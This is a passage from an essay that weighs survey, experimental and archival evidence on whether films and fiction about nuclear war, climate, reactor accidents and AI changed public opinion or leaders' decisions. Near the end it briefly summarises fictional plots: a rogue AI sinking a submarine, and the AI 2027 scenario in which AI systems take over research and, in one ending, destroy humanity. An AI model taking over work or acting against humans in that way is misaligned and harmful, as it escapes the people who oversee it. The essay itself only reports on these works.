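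The film prompted some viewers to ring an antinuclear group's free telephone number and to contact PSR and similar organisations, mainly, according to Fiske, to find out more. She found no sign of large numbers of calls or letters to the White House, Congress or the press. Overpeck, however, relying on newspaper reports, writes that the White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them. Both may be describing the same calls, since a switchboard can be very busy for one evening without any lasting protest. ABC reported about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and most were supportive.

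Crossen and colleagues also checked messages to officials, counselling services and antinuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not started a new movement. Campaigners used it to recruit, but they had been active for years and would have held some of their events anyway.

Anecdotes from the following months are mixed. Overpeck quotes a high-school student who expected to vote for the first time with the nuclear issue in mind and thought the film "had something to do with that". Another student said he and his friends considered it a flop and soon stopped talking about it.

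### Why so large an audience changed its mind so little

Strong existing support for a freeze can't fully explain why opinion didn't change, because opinion on military spending didn't change either, and the public was divided on that issue. In Adams's 1987 poll, neither "too much" nor "about right" had a majority.

Fear, too, was already high. Powell collected answers to 44 poll questions about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. In 1982, an average of 40% of respondents expected one, compared with 39% in 1983 and 22.5% in 1991. The one-point fall from 1982 to 1983 means little because Powell averaged questions with different wordings and time spans, and wording affects the answers a great deal. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, almost twice Powell's highest yearly average.

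A question that pollsters repeated in the same words is more informative. In June 1983, 51% of respondents said they worried "a lot" about the possibility of nuclear war. The figure was 59% by late September and 60% on 8 December, after the film, so most of the increase came before the broadcast. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board, and this may have worried Americans more than the film did. The film may also have caused a brief rise in worry that had passed by December.

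Viewers also judged the film by their existing politics. After the broadcast, a television news programme interviewed two families, the Levys, who supported deterrence, and the Bartons, who wanted a freeze. Gene Levy called the film propaganda and said it had not changed his opinion. The Bartons thought it was a slap in the face for complacent people. Both families agreed about which side the film was on. They had already demonstrated for their causes, so they were not typical viewers, but the rise in support for Reagan suggests that less committed viewers could also interpret the film as backing his policies.

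In my view, the most convincing explanation is that *The Day After* did not address the question on which people disagreed. Supporters of a freeze and supporters of deterrence agreed that nuclear war would be terrible but disagreed about how to prevent one, which the film barely covers. ABC dropped a reference to the American missiles due to go to Western Europe because supporters of deterrence considered it inflammatory. A viewer could accept everything in the film and still believe that a large arsenal was the best protection. This would explain why people's picture of the aftermath changed while their opinions on policy didn't.

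Fiske offers a more general explanation, which is that political preferences come from lifelong values, membership of social groups and traumatic events in history, and the media mostly reinforce them. By drawing attention to an issue, a film should strengthen people's existing feelings about it. That fits the interviews with the two families, but it also implies that the public became more polarised, and the surveys contain little evidence of that.

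### Concern and despair

Frightened people do not all respond in the same way. Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that what others had called nuclear anxiety was two separate things. According to Powell's description of their results, students high in nuclear concern worried often about the risk of war, while students high in nuclear despair thought that nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive.

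Students' concern and despair were uncorrelated. Concerned students were more interested in government and social issues and more inclined to take part in politics. Despairing students were less interested in these subjects, distrusted many political institutions and were more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities.

These are correlations, and despair about nuclear war may not have caused the rest. A teenager who already feels worthless may be pessimistic about everything, including human survival. But the distinction between concern and despair still matters when measuring a film's effect. If a film makes some viewers more concerned and others more despairing, answers to a question about "fear of nuclear war" will show an increase, even though the concerned viewers become more politically active and the despairing ones less.

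*The Day After* may have increased both despair and concern. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers had a lower sense of efficacy, which looks like despair, and a stronger intention to act, which looks like concern. Their survey did not use Diamond and Bachman's measures, though, and it is easier to tell an interviewer that you intend to act than to write to Congress. Fiske's portrait of antinuclear activists supports the idea that the combination matters. These activists thought about nuclear war every day and had vivid images of it, but they also believed that citizens could prevent it. The film gave viewers the images but no reason to believe that they could prevent nuclear war.

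Powell looked for despair in national polls and found mixed results. The share of Americans who said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war rose from 53% in March 1982 to 63% in November 1985. The film may have contributed to the rise, but the surveys were more than three years apart. Not wanting to survive is also not quite despair in Diamond and Bachman's sense, because someone can prefer a quick death in a nuclear war and still think there won't be one. Over the same period, if anything, fewer Americans expected a war.

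Well before the broadcast, many people were already coping by trying not to think about nuclear war. In a Newsweek poll in autumn 1981, 47% said they were concerned about it but tried to put it out of their minds, while 18% said they often thought and worried about it. The proportions were almost the same the following March. A film can interrupt that habit for an evening, but the quick decline in the issue's salience suggests that most viewers soon went back to avoiding it.

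### Other nuclear-war films

The closest comparison with *The Day After* is a documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, whose effects Donald Granberg and N. Faye studied in 1970. According to Fiske, it made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences. These effects are strikingly similar to those of *The Day After*, even though the documentary showed real victims and had far less publicity. The excitement around the ABC broadcast is therefore unlikely to be the only reason its viewers became less keen to survive.

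Claims about how the most famous nuclear-war films affected public opinion usually rest on anecdote. *On the Beach* (1959) shows people in Australia waiting for fallout that has already killed everyone further north. *The War Game* (1965), which Peter Watkins made for the BBC, depicts a nuclear attack on Britain. The BBC did not show it on television until 1985. *Threads* (1984), also from the BBC, follows families in Sheffield through a nuclear war and the years after it. Many people remember these films as terrifying. Their memories are good evidence that the films made a lasting impression on them, but not that the films changed the opinions of audiences as a whole.

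Overpeck found that scholars of nuclear films had mostly analysed what the films meant and assumed that audiences understood them in the same way. He cites Garth Jowett, who conceded that it was unclear whether the early atomic films had worked as propaganda but then asserted that they must have had an effect. *The Apocalypse Will Be Televised*, a thesis on nuclear programmes on American television in the 1980s, similarly argues from the programmes themselves that they probably confused viewers by mixing fact and fiction. Viewers of *The Day After*, however, seem to have come away with a fairly clear picture of what would follow an attack.

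Long-term trends in public opinion can't isolate the effect of the films. The share of Americans who rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40% in the 1950s to about 70% in 1983. *On the Beach* came out during that time, but the superpowers also built thousands of long-range missiles, which alone gave people good reason to become more pessimistic.

*The War Game* would have been difficult to study even if researchers had tried at the time, because its cinema audience was self-selected. Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025) was released on Netflix after a short cinema run, so people watched it on different days. Researchers therefore could not repeat the national surveys of November 1983, which centred on a single evening. They would need to follow the same people for weeks or randomly assign some of them to watch it.

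The film also differs from *The Day After* in its subject. Officials have less than twenty minutes to respond to a missile heading for Chicago, and the story ends before viewers learn what happens to the city. If viewers of *The Day After* changed their minds mainly about what it showed, Bigelow's audience should not become more pessimistic about shelters or food supplies. Researchers would do better to ask viewers how reliable they think missile defences are and how long a president would have to decide.

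## What did films about climate, reactor accidents and epidemics do?

Twentieth Century Fox released *The Day After Tomorrow* in about 80 countries in May 2004. There was no single evening when half a country watched it, so researchers in the United States, Britain and Germany recruited viewers at cinemas or identified them through national surveys. Their results don't entirely agree.

In Roland Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down the ocean current that carries heat to the North Atlantic, and an ice age begins within days. The American vice president ignores a climate scientist's warnings, a tidal wave floods Manhattan, and the scientist walks through the snow to rescue his son. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) compared the plot with the science of the time and concluded that a shutdown of the current was possible, but that a new ice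 age was very improbable and the film's instant freezing was false.

As with *The Day After*, people predicted opposite effects. Environmental campaigners hoped the film would build public support, while many climate scientists feared that audiences would dismiss climate change along with the film.

### Three countries

In an essay named after the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, Anthony Leiserowitz describes national surveys of Americans that he ran a week before the film's release, about three weeks after it and four months later. The second survey included extra filmgoers so that he could compare them with everyone else, as he explained in *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004). Among viewers, 83% were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could bring on an ice age, to support climate policy and to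 say they would change their behaviour. For example, more of them said their next car would be fuel-efficient, according to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*.

Leiserowitz believes that the film caused these differences, which remained after he controlled for demographics and politics. But people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they want to see a film about the climate. He says 10% of the population saw the film. If 11.4% of concerned people and 6.3% of unconcerned people went to see it, the 11-point gap would appear even if the film had no effect. He doesn't report results from the four-month survey in the essay, so it contains no evidence that the differences lasted.

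Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, gave 301 cinemagoers in Norwich a questionnaire after they bought their tickets and a nearly identical one as they came out. The researchers named their university but not their climate centre, and mixed climate questions with others about terrorism, AIDS and poverty. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale. About 26% of viewers became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% did not change. The rise is about 0.2 standard deviations, close to the average for filmed and broadcast stories in Rahmani and colleagues' data.

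Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, but hardly more about terrorism, AIDS or poverty. The film seems to have made people think about environmental damage more broadly. If it had only put them in a bad mood, as Johnson and Tversky did with a story about a single death, concern about all five problems should have risen.

As they left the film, 44% of viewers said they would try to do more about climate change, and another 25% said they would start with something small. Only 3% planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. Lowe and colleagues don't report viewers' answers to the same questions before the film, so some may already have had these intentions.

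Reusswig and colleagues ran a larger study of the same design, with 1,118 filmgoers in six German cities. The share who called a change in the global climate "very probable" fell from 42% before the film to 26% afterwards. Most of those who changed their answer moved one step, to "rather probable", and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from 9% to 11%.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
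|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Viewers with non-viewers | Same viewers before and after | Same viewers before and after |
| Concern or danger | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of others | Concern 4.20 → 4.39 (out of 5) | "Extremely dangerous" for humanity: 56% → 56% |
| Likelihood | Viewers more convinced that climate change is real | Will experience it in own lifetime: 5.55 → 5.32 (out of 8) | "Very probable": 42% → 26% |
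| Willingness to act | Viewers more willing | 44% would try to do more (after only) | "Hard for me personally to do something": 42% → 41% agree |

The British and German studies had no comparison group that had not seen the film, and both surveyed viewers again only minutes after it ended. The British rise in concern is small enough that viewers could have produced it by trying to please the researchers. That can't explain the fall in perceived likelihood, because viewers would expect climate researchers to want a rise.

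### Why climate change seemed less probable

Reusswig and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Their explanation, which they call highly speculative, is that German viewers had expected gradual warming that would hurt mainly distant countries, but the film showed them a sudden, cold disaster that destroyed New York. In their account, viewers doubted that this would happen and applied the same doubt to "climate change" when the questionnaire asked about it.

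Their answers to an open question about what they had learned fit this account. About 19% mentioned the role of ocean currents and 15% cold or an ice age, ideas that were new to most of them.

Random changes of mind are unlikely to explain the fall, because they would run in both directions about equally, whereas 230 people moved from "very probable" to "rather probable" and only 63 moved the other way. Only 10% of viewers called the film pure fiction, while 79% said that it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis. Of that 79%, just 24% called climate change very probable afterwards, compared with 42% of the whole audience beforehand. The figure was 43% among the 11% who thought the film simply showed what science had found. It was 17% among those who called the film pure fiction, but they were too few to account for the whole fall. The less realistic people found the film, the less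 likely they were to call climate change very probable, although people who already doubted climate change may also have been quicker to find the film unrealistic.

Some people in Norwich had the same reaction. One asked, "how can you freeze the world in a day?" Another complained that he could not tell which parts of the film were true, and thought it would have had more impact if he had known.

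German viewers became more alarmed about their own country even though they judged the harm less likely. The share who thought climate change extremely dangerous for Germany rose from 22% to 32%. Because perceived likelihood and perceived severity moved in opposite directions, a survey with a single question about "risk" might have found no effect.

After seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*, viewers were more likely to pick cold spells and rising seas as the most dangerous consequences of climate change, and less likely to pick heat, drought and food shortages. *The Day After* had also changed how people pictured a catastrophe, but it showed survivors in Kansas City suffering roughly what real survivors of a nuclear war would, whereas Emmerich's ice age led viewers away from the dangers that scientists considered most likely.

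Among German viewers of Emmerich's *The Day After Tomorrow*, the share who thought that humanity could at least partly hold back climate change rose from 45% to 55%. Schofield and Pavelchak found the opposite effect after *The Day After*, whose viewers became less confident that they could help prevent a nuclear war. The endings may account for some of the difference. *The Day After* closes on a dying man in the ruins of his home, while in Emmerich's film the scientist finds his son alive and the politician who ignored the scientist admits on television that he was wrong.

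Opinions about policy changed less. About 80% of the German audience wanted their country to do more in international climate policy, both before and after seeing the film. The share who agreed that governments should wait for more certain science fell from 25% to 20%, perhaps because the character who argues for waiting is the villain.

### Can the American and German results both be right?

American viewers of the film were more convinced than non-viewers that climate change was real, while German viewers became less convinced after seeing it. Both findings can be true if the people who went to see the film were already unusually convinced.

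German filmgoers were already slightly more convinced of climate change than the general public before they saw the film. Reusswig and colleagues cite a representative national survey from about the same time, in which 85% of Germans were totally or rather convinced that climate change would happen. Among the filmgoers, 91% thought it very or rather probable before the film and 89% did afterwards. A researcher who compared viewers with the public only after the release might have credited the film with a difference that already existed. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different wording. It also depends on counting both positive answers together, since only 26% of viewers gave the strongest answer after the film, against 34% of the public. The American comparison has the same weakness.

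It is hard to say how strongly the subject attracted viewers. In Germany, 36% gave interest in the climate as a reason for coming. In Norwich, only 5% said they were interested in films about climate or the environment, while 74% said they had liked the trailer. The German surveyors had introduced themselves as climate researchers, which probably encouraged people to mention the climate.

### From viewers to the nation

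Leiserowitz argues that the film proves stories can have "social impact at scale". Suppose that he is right about the cause and that all 11 points of the difference in concern were due to the film. With a tenth of Americans watching, concern across the country would have risen by

0.10 × 11 = 1.1 points.

Ordinary polls would have missed that. With an audience as large as *The Day After*'s, the same effect on viewers would have raised national concern by 6 points.

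The film's publicity reached many people who never bought a ticket. Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart found that traffic to six websites about global warming was higher than usual from 10 days before the release until 19 days after it. The early rise must have come from advertising and news coverage, because the film had not yet opened. However, website traffic measures people's attention to global warming rather than their opinions about it.

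### A month later

Lowe and colleagues invited their Norwich viewers to discussion groups four weeks after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, and 11 people came. One said the film had made him recycle more. Most described a brief concern that everyday life had pushed aside. One viewer thought the film had affected him only in the way every film does. He remembered *28 Days Later* more vividly. That film, about an epidemic that turns people into something like zombies, had left him wondering for about a month how he would survive.

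German viewers' doubts seem to have lasted longer than British viewers' sense of urgency. Reusswig and colleagues reached 101 of their participants by telephone about four weeks after the film. Of the 99 who rated the probability of climate change all three times, 48 called it very probable before the film, 30 just afterwards and 33 a month later. The group is small and volunteered for the call, but the pattern fits the idea that feelings fade faster than beliefs.

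A randomised experiment gives better evidence that these effects fade. The literary scholar Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, with Leiserowitz and others at Yale, tested two short stories. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" is set in a future American Southwest ruined by drought, and Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is a realistic story, set in the present, about people avoiding the subject of climate change. A control group read a story by David Foster Wallace. According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test of the Effects of Reading Climate Fiction*, the participants came from the middle of the range of American opinion, people whom the Yale researchers classify as "concerned" or "cautious" about global warming.

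In *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, Schneider-Mayerson reports on readers of two climate stories, one showing a catastrophe and the other an uncomfortable conversation. Straight after reading either story, people were more likely to think that climate change would harm them personally, that it would cause droughts and poverty, and that it deserved a higher priority. These effects were small to medium, and apparently differed little between the stories. When the team questioned the same people a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant.

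Schneider-Mayerson thinks the effect of a single short story is a lower limit, because people usually read whole novels and meet the same message elsewhere. He may be right about the amount of exposure, but the experiment also tested the stories on an unusually promising audience. In his separate survey of 161 people who had read climate novels, readers tended to be younger, more liberal and already more worried about the climate than non-readers. The stories moved people in the middle, who are less likely to pick up such a book.

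Television drama may do somewhat better over a shorter period. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a randomised trial with 1,014 participants, tested an episode of the political series *Madam Secretary* that dealt with climate change. It measured beliefs before viewing, straight after, and again after 3 to 5 days and 7 to 10 days. The episode strengthened belief in climate change and support for government action, among other attitudes. These effects tended to shrink, but many were still detectable at the last measurement. The trial did not test whether they lasted beyond ten days.

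### Stories that show people what to do

One Norwich viewer said the film had made her want to do something, "but I didn't quite know what I could do". Another thought that a BBC production would have ended with some advice. In Witte's theory of fear, people act on a threat when they see a response that works, so stories that include such a response should change behaviour more than stories about disaster alone.

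In *The narrative of policy change*, Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023) showed some of about 6,000 participants a short fictional film about campaigners who help bring about the Inflation Reduction Act, an American climate law. The film raised belief in governments' responsiveness to citizens by 0.5 standard deviations, while plain information about the law raised it by 0.07. The film also increased donations to lobbying groups by 19% and the number of people who looked up climate marches by 54%.

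*Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations* describes a British experiment with 1,085 adults. People who watched an animation about someone taking action for the environment gave more to charity. People who read the same story as text gave no more than those given scientific information.

By contrast, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, in some cases written as if by the reader's own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations than the report did, but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations.

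These experiments differ in other ways besides whether the story shows a solution, so they can't establish that showing one is what matters. No one has yet tested *The Day After Tomorrow* with and without a scene of effective action. Even when a story makes people want to act, they may not act usefully. For example, a teacher in Texas told Schneider-Mayerson that Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight Behavior* had made her reconsider her priorities, and her household then began using recyclable shopping bags.

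Readers can also respond to a story in ways its writer would not want. Bacigalupi intended readers of his novel *The Water Knife* to sympathise with its desperate migrants fleeing drought. Many did, but a cashier in Pennsylvania who described himself as very liberal wrote that he was frightened of what people without water might do to him to get his water.

### A satire that may have divided its audience

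In Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers can't persuade politicians and television hosts to take an approaching comet, which stands for climate change, seriously. Netflix users streamed 322 million hours of the film in about two weeks. Svoboda, in *The phenomenon of 'Don't Look Up' (Part 2)*, divided that figure by the running time to get an upper estimate of 140 million viewings, compared with about 89 million cinema tickets for *The Day After Tomorrow*.

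Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, report that the film pushed people apart. In a national survey with over 2,700 responses, watching it made Democrats 1% more supportive of immediate government action on climate, and independents 9% more supportive, but Republicans 15% less. If these are percentage points, and if 40% of viewers were Democrats, 35% independents and 25% Republicans (shares invented for this example), the average change would be

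0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 9 − 0.25 × 15 = −0.2 points.

An ordinary before-and-after poll of viewers would have shown no change. However, Marshall and Lu do not explain how they separated a change of opinion from a pre-existing difference. For example, Republicans who already disliked climate policy may have watched the film to see what the argument was about.

In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne surveyed 2,045 Americans four to five months after the film's release. Viewers who had been deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental views, among both Republicans and Democrats. This doesn't contradict Marshall and Lu, since Republicans who felt mocked by the film were unlikely to become absorbed in it. The survey also doesn't show that absorption changed anyone's mind, because people who already agreed with the film probably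 found it easier to become absorbed in.

### The film that came true in twelve days

*The China Syndrome* opened in American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In it, a television crew secretly films an emergency at a Californian nuclear plant, and an engineer discovers that someone has faked the safety records. Twelve days later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

People often credit the film with helping to turn Americans against nuclear power. In its summary of the grant for Leiserowitz's research, the National Science Foundation (2004) named it and *Jaws* as films that seemed to have influenced how people saw risks, but described the evidence as "anecdotal".

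Polls taken before the film and after the accident cannot separate their effects. Suppose opposition to new reactors rose from 30% in early March to 45% in April (these figures are invented). The accident might have caused all 15 points, or it might have caused 12 and the film 3. Or the film might have had no effect by itself but made the accident more frightening, because people who had just watched engineers panic over a falling water level could picture what might be happening in Pennsylvania. Daniel and Musgrave's idea of synthetic experience would predict this. In that case, part of the increase would have required both the film and the accident, so it could not be divided between them.

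A poll taken in the twelve days between the film's release and the accident would show the effect of the film alone, but only on people who had rushed to see it. Asking people in April whether they had seen the film would help little, because the accident gave frightened people a reason to go. April polls in a country where the film opened months later would offer a cleaner comparison, because they would reflect only the accident. However, the accident would probably have worried people less the further they lived from it.

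The timing of Three Mile Island also gave *The China Syndrome* an unusually good chance of influencing attitudes. The accident happened two weeks after the film came out, when early viewers could still have been feeling its influence, since many effects in the *Madam Secretary* trial were still present after 7 to 10 days. One of the Norwich viewers expected his concern to fade "until the next thing triggers it to the forefront". A reactor accident so soon after a film about one is a strong trigger, and nothing comparable followed *The Day After Tomorrow* that summer.

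A film's effect on attitudes is hard to measure when a real event prompts people to watch it. Many people watched *Contagion* (2011), a film about a deadly new virus, in early 2020 because COVID-19 was spreading. A survey that spring could have found its viewers more worried about infection than other people even if the film had no effect on them. The series *Chernobyl* (2019) would be easier to study because it appeared 33 years after the accident, so surveys just before and after the broadcasts would not mix the effect of the series with that of the accident.

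## Can a film matter without changing public opinion?

Surveys found that *The Day After* hardly changed Americans' views on nuclear policy. But they could not have detected an effect on President Reagan, who saw the film six weeks before the public did. A film can also give campaigners an occasion to recruit, or give officials and journalists something to argue about, without changing the average citizen's opinion. The evidence for this kind of influence comes from diaries, memos and press reports instead of polls.

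### How to tell whether a film influenced a leader

Researchers cannot randomly assign leaders to watch films, so claims about a film's effect on a leader depend on documents. Strong evidence would be a document written before anyone knew how events would turn out, showing that the leader's views differed before and after seeing the film. An order to officials that mentioned the film would be stronger, especially if it led to a decision they were not already planning.

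Later recollections are weaker evidence, because people often credit a film whether or not it mattered. A film is easier to remember than a briefing paper, interviewers ask about it, and its makers want it to have been important.

Some invented numbers show how much the type of evidence matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a film influenced a decision. Suppose also that the chance of finding a memo, written at the time, ordering a study because of the film is 50% if the film influenced the decision and 5% if it didn't. Finding the memo raises the odds tenfold to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%. Now suppose that an aide would credit the film thirty years later in 80% of cases where it mattered and 60% of cases where it didn't. Hearing the aide's story alone multiplies the original odds by only 1.33, which raises the probability from 20% to 25%.

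### Reagan and *The Day After*

President Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he wrote that the film was very effective and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". The diary is strong evidence that the film upset him, but it does not show that the film changed his mind, because deterrence was already his policy.

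By 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan saw the film as a publicity problem. In that day's *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that his administration would "take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policies.

His actions fit the diary. According to Overpeck, Reagan kept insisting that new American missiles go to Western Europe because he thought they would push the Soviets back into negotiations. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the film showed him a nuclear war could not be won. When he realised that some American and Soviet officers thought otherwise, he ordered faster research into missile defence. But he had announced the missile-defence programme in March, months before he saw the film. The memoirs repeat the diary's words about the film almost exactly, so they are not independent evidence on that point.

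People who claim that *The Day After* helped to end the Cold War usually point to the treaty of December 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including the ones Reagan had sent to Europe. The treaty came four years after the film, and Reagan had first proposed scrapping such missiles in 1981.

Other events also gave Reagan reasons to seek talks. In early November 1983 the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. On 18 November, the day he called the film propaganda, Reagan also wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should reassure them. He had just been briefed on the American plan for nuclear war, which he described as "a most sobering experience". Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that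 he later considered intelligence about the Soviet alarm and wrote, "I'd like to go face to face & explore this with them." He gave as his reason that the Soviets might be frightened of the United States, and did not mention the film.

*The Day After* may still have made Reagan more receptive to the briefing and the intelligence. Neither his diary nor the people who knew him can rule that out. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched films with the Reagans, said in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that it was "just not true" that films had influenced Reagan's nuclear or Soviet policy. But this is a later recollection too, and a former aide may not want people to think the president got his policies from films.

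### *WarGames* and computer security

The evidence is better for *WarGames*, a 1983 thriller in which a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone and nearly starts a nuclear war. The Reagan Library's list of films shown to the president confirms that he saw it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. (*The Day After* isn't on the list, although the diary shows that he watched it, so the list is incomplete.)

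Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews and Reagan Library documents. The following Wednesday, Reagan described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress at a White House meeting about arms talks. He asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether someone could break into the most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". In Kaplan's account, the question set off 15 months of memos and studies that ended in NSDD-145, a classified directive on computer security.

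An early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), partly supports this account. In a note attached to the draft that September, a CIA official wrote that a member of the National Security Council staff had brought together a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw the film. The official noted that the draft now also covered computers, a significant change in scope. One would expect this change if Reagan's question had prompted the work.

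But neither the draft nor the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), mentions the film. The final text justifies the new policy by citing advances in microelectronics, which were erasing the distinction between telecommunications and computing. Officials might have updated a 1977 policy for that reason alone.

Some experts had been worried for years. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation think tank, had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. His friend Donald Latham, the directive's main author, also knew that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese systems, and that other countries could do the same to the United States. This is why Vessey could answer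 the president within a week. The film probably had more effect on when the issue reached the president and how much attention it got than on what the experts recommended.

Ware had also advised the film's writers. When they doubted that a hacker could reach a military computer by telephone, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open to work from home at weekends. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, told MEL Magazine that the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties, and that he arranged the Camp David screening by calling Nancy Reagan's office. An expert's warning reached the president through a family friend in the film business, and would have done so even if the film had failed at the box office.

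David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this "The WarGames Effect". He told the magazine that many scientists advise on films because they hope to frighten the public into supporting a cause. For example, the advisers on two 1998 films about objects from space threatening the Earth wanted people to stop laughing at the threat.

New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that lawmakers also saw clips from the film during hearings on anti-hacking legislation. Somebody evidently thought the clips would help the argument, but showing them isn't evidence that they changed any votes. Congress later overrode NSDD-145 because the directive would have put the NSA in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's.

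### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. That day Fortune (2023) reported that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David one weekend. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

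Two days later, a second article in Fortune (2023) said the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order. Reed's remark doesn't support that, because it implies Biden was probably already worried. The original report, in Fortune (2023), also describes months of meetings before officials drafted the order. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings, and Biden questioned technology executives and civil society groups several times.

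Reed was in the room and spoke around the time of the order, so he is a better witness than someone recalling it decades later. His remark is reasonable evidence that the film added to Biden's worry, but nothing suggests the order would have been different without the film.

### How campaigners use films

Overpeck's research in the archives of the nuclear freeze movement shows how much work campaigners put into organising around *The Day After*. From late summer 1983, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign and two other national groups, including Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), coordinated their plans for the film. Activists obtained advance copies, and local groups received kits for viewing parties with discussion guides. The organisers adapted these guides from material ABC had helped produce.

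The movement also wanted airtime. PSR members alone appeared on more than 150 television and 100 radio programmes in the day before and after the broadcast. The Freeze campaign wrote a manual for members who were not used to interviews, advising them to write down "good quotes" in advance. One activist boasted to the New York Times that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue".

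Some people formed new groups because of the film. In Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the film is set, a group called Let Lawrence Live held a candlelight vigil that drew more than 500 people. The town's mayor offered Lawrence as the site for a summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader.

These efforts do not show how much campaigners gained from the film. PSR wrote afterwards that more people seemed to want to become active, but cited no research. The publicity also helped the campaigners' opponents. The preacher Jerry Falwell demanded equal time on ABC for supporters of deterrence, and Reagan's officials used the discussion after the film to defend his policies.

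Scholars often assert that popular culture influences global policy, but they rarely check this by observing the people involved. The political scientist Charli Carpenter did so in the campaign to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and attended important events to explore how science fiction affects politics.

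The campaign took advantage of at least one new release. In February 2014, as a remake of *RoboCop* opened in cinemas, its website published an article titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

Campaigners' accounts of their own motives are not fully reliable. Someone who wants diplomats to take autonomous weapons seriously has a reason to play down the influence of *The Terminator*, and may have forgotten seeing it as a teenager. Still, Carpenter's observations at events give her some evidence that does not depend on campaigners' memories.

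### *AI 2027* in Washington

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published a written scenario called *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional AI company whose systems take over AI research, and in one of its two endings AI wipes out humanity. Readers disagreed about what kind of work it was. Inference Magazine's article, also titled *AI 2027*, recommended reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade.

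At least one very senior official read Kokotajlo's paper. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had "actually read the paper", though he had not listened to Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). This is better evidence than most claims of this kind have, because Vance said it himself, on the record, soon after the paper was published.

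It is less clear what Vance took from it. When Douthat raised the possibility of pausing AI development, Vance didn't dismiss it, but he worried about what China would do. Some supporters of the scenario thought that getting a vice president to discuss a pause at all was a remarkable achievement for a single piece of writing. Critics replied that he had read it mainly as a warning about competition with China. American officials had worried about China for years, so he may have shared that worry without the scenario. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*, so if *AI 2027* influenced policy, it did not move policy towards a pause.

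Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also paid attention to the scenario. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry when one of its authors moved the predicted date back. Marcus, a longstanding critic of such forecasts, had already complained that people were taking "a work of fiction" too seriously. A specific date probably helped the scenario get noticed, but it also gave critics an easy way to discredit it.

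Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* had spread further than his team expected and that they thought it had improved the debate. The team has since written a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which assumes that the government follows their recommendations.

### A scenario that may have moved share prices

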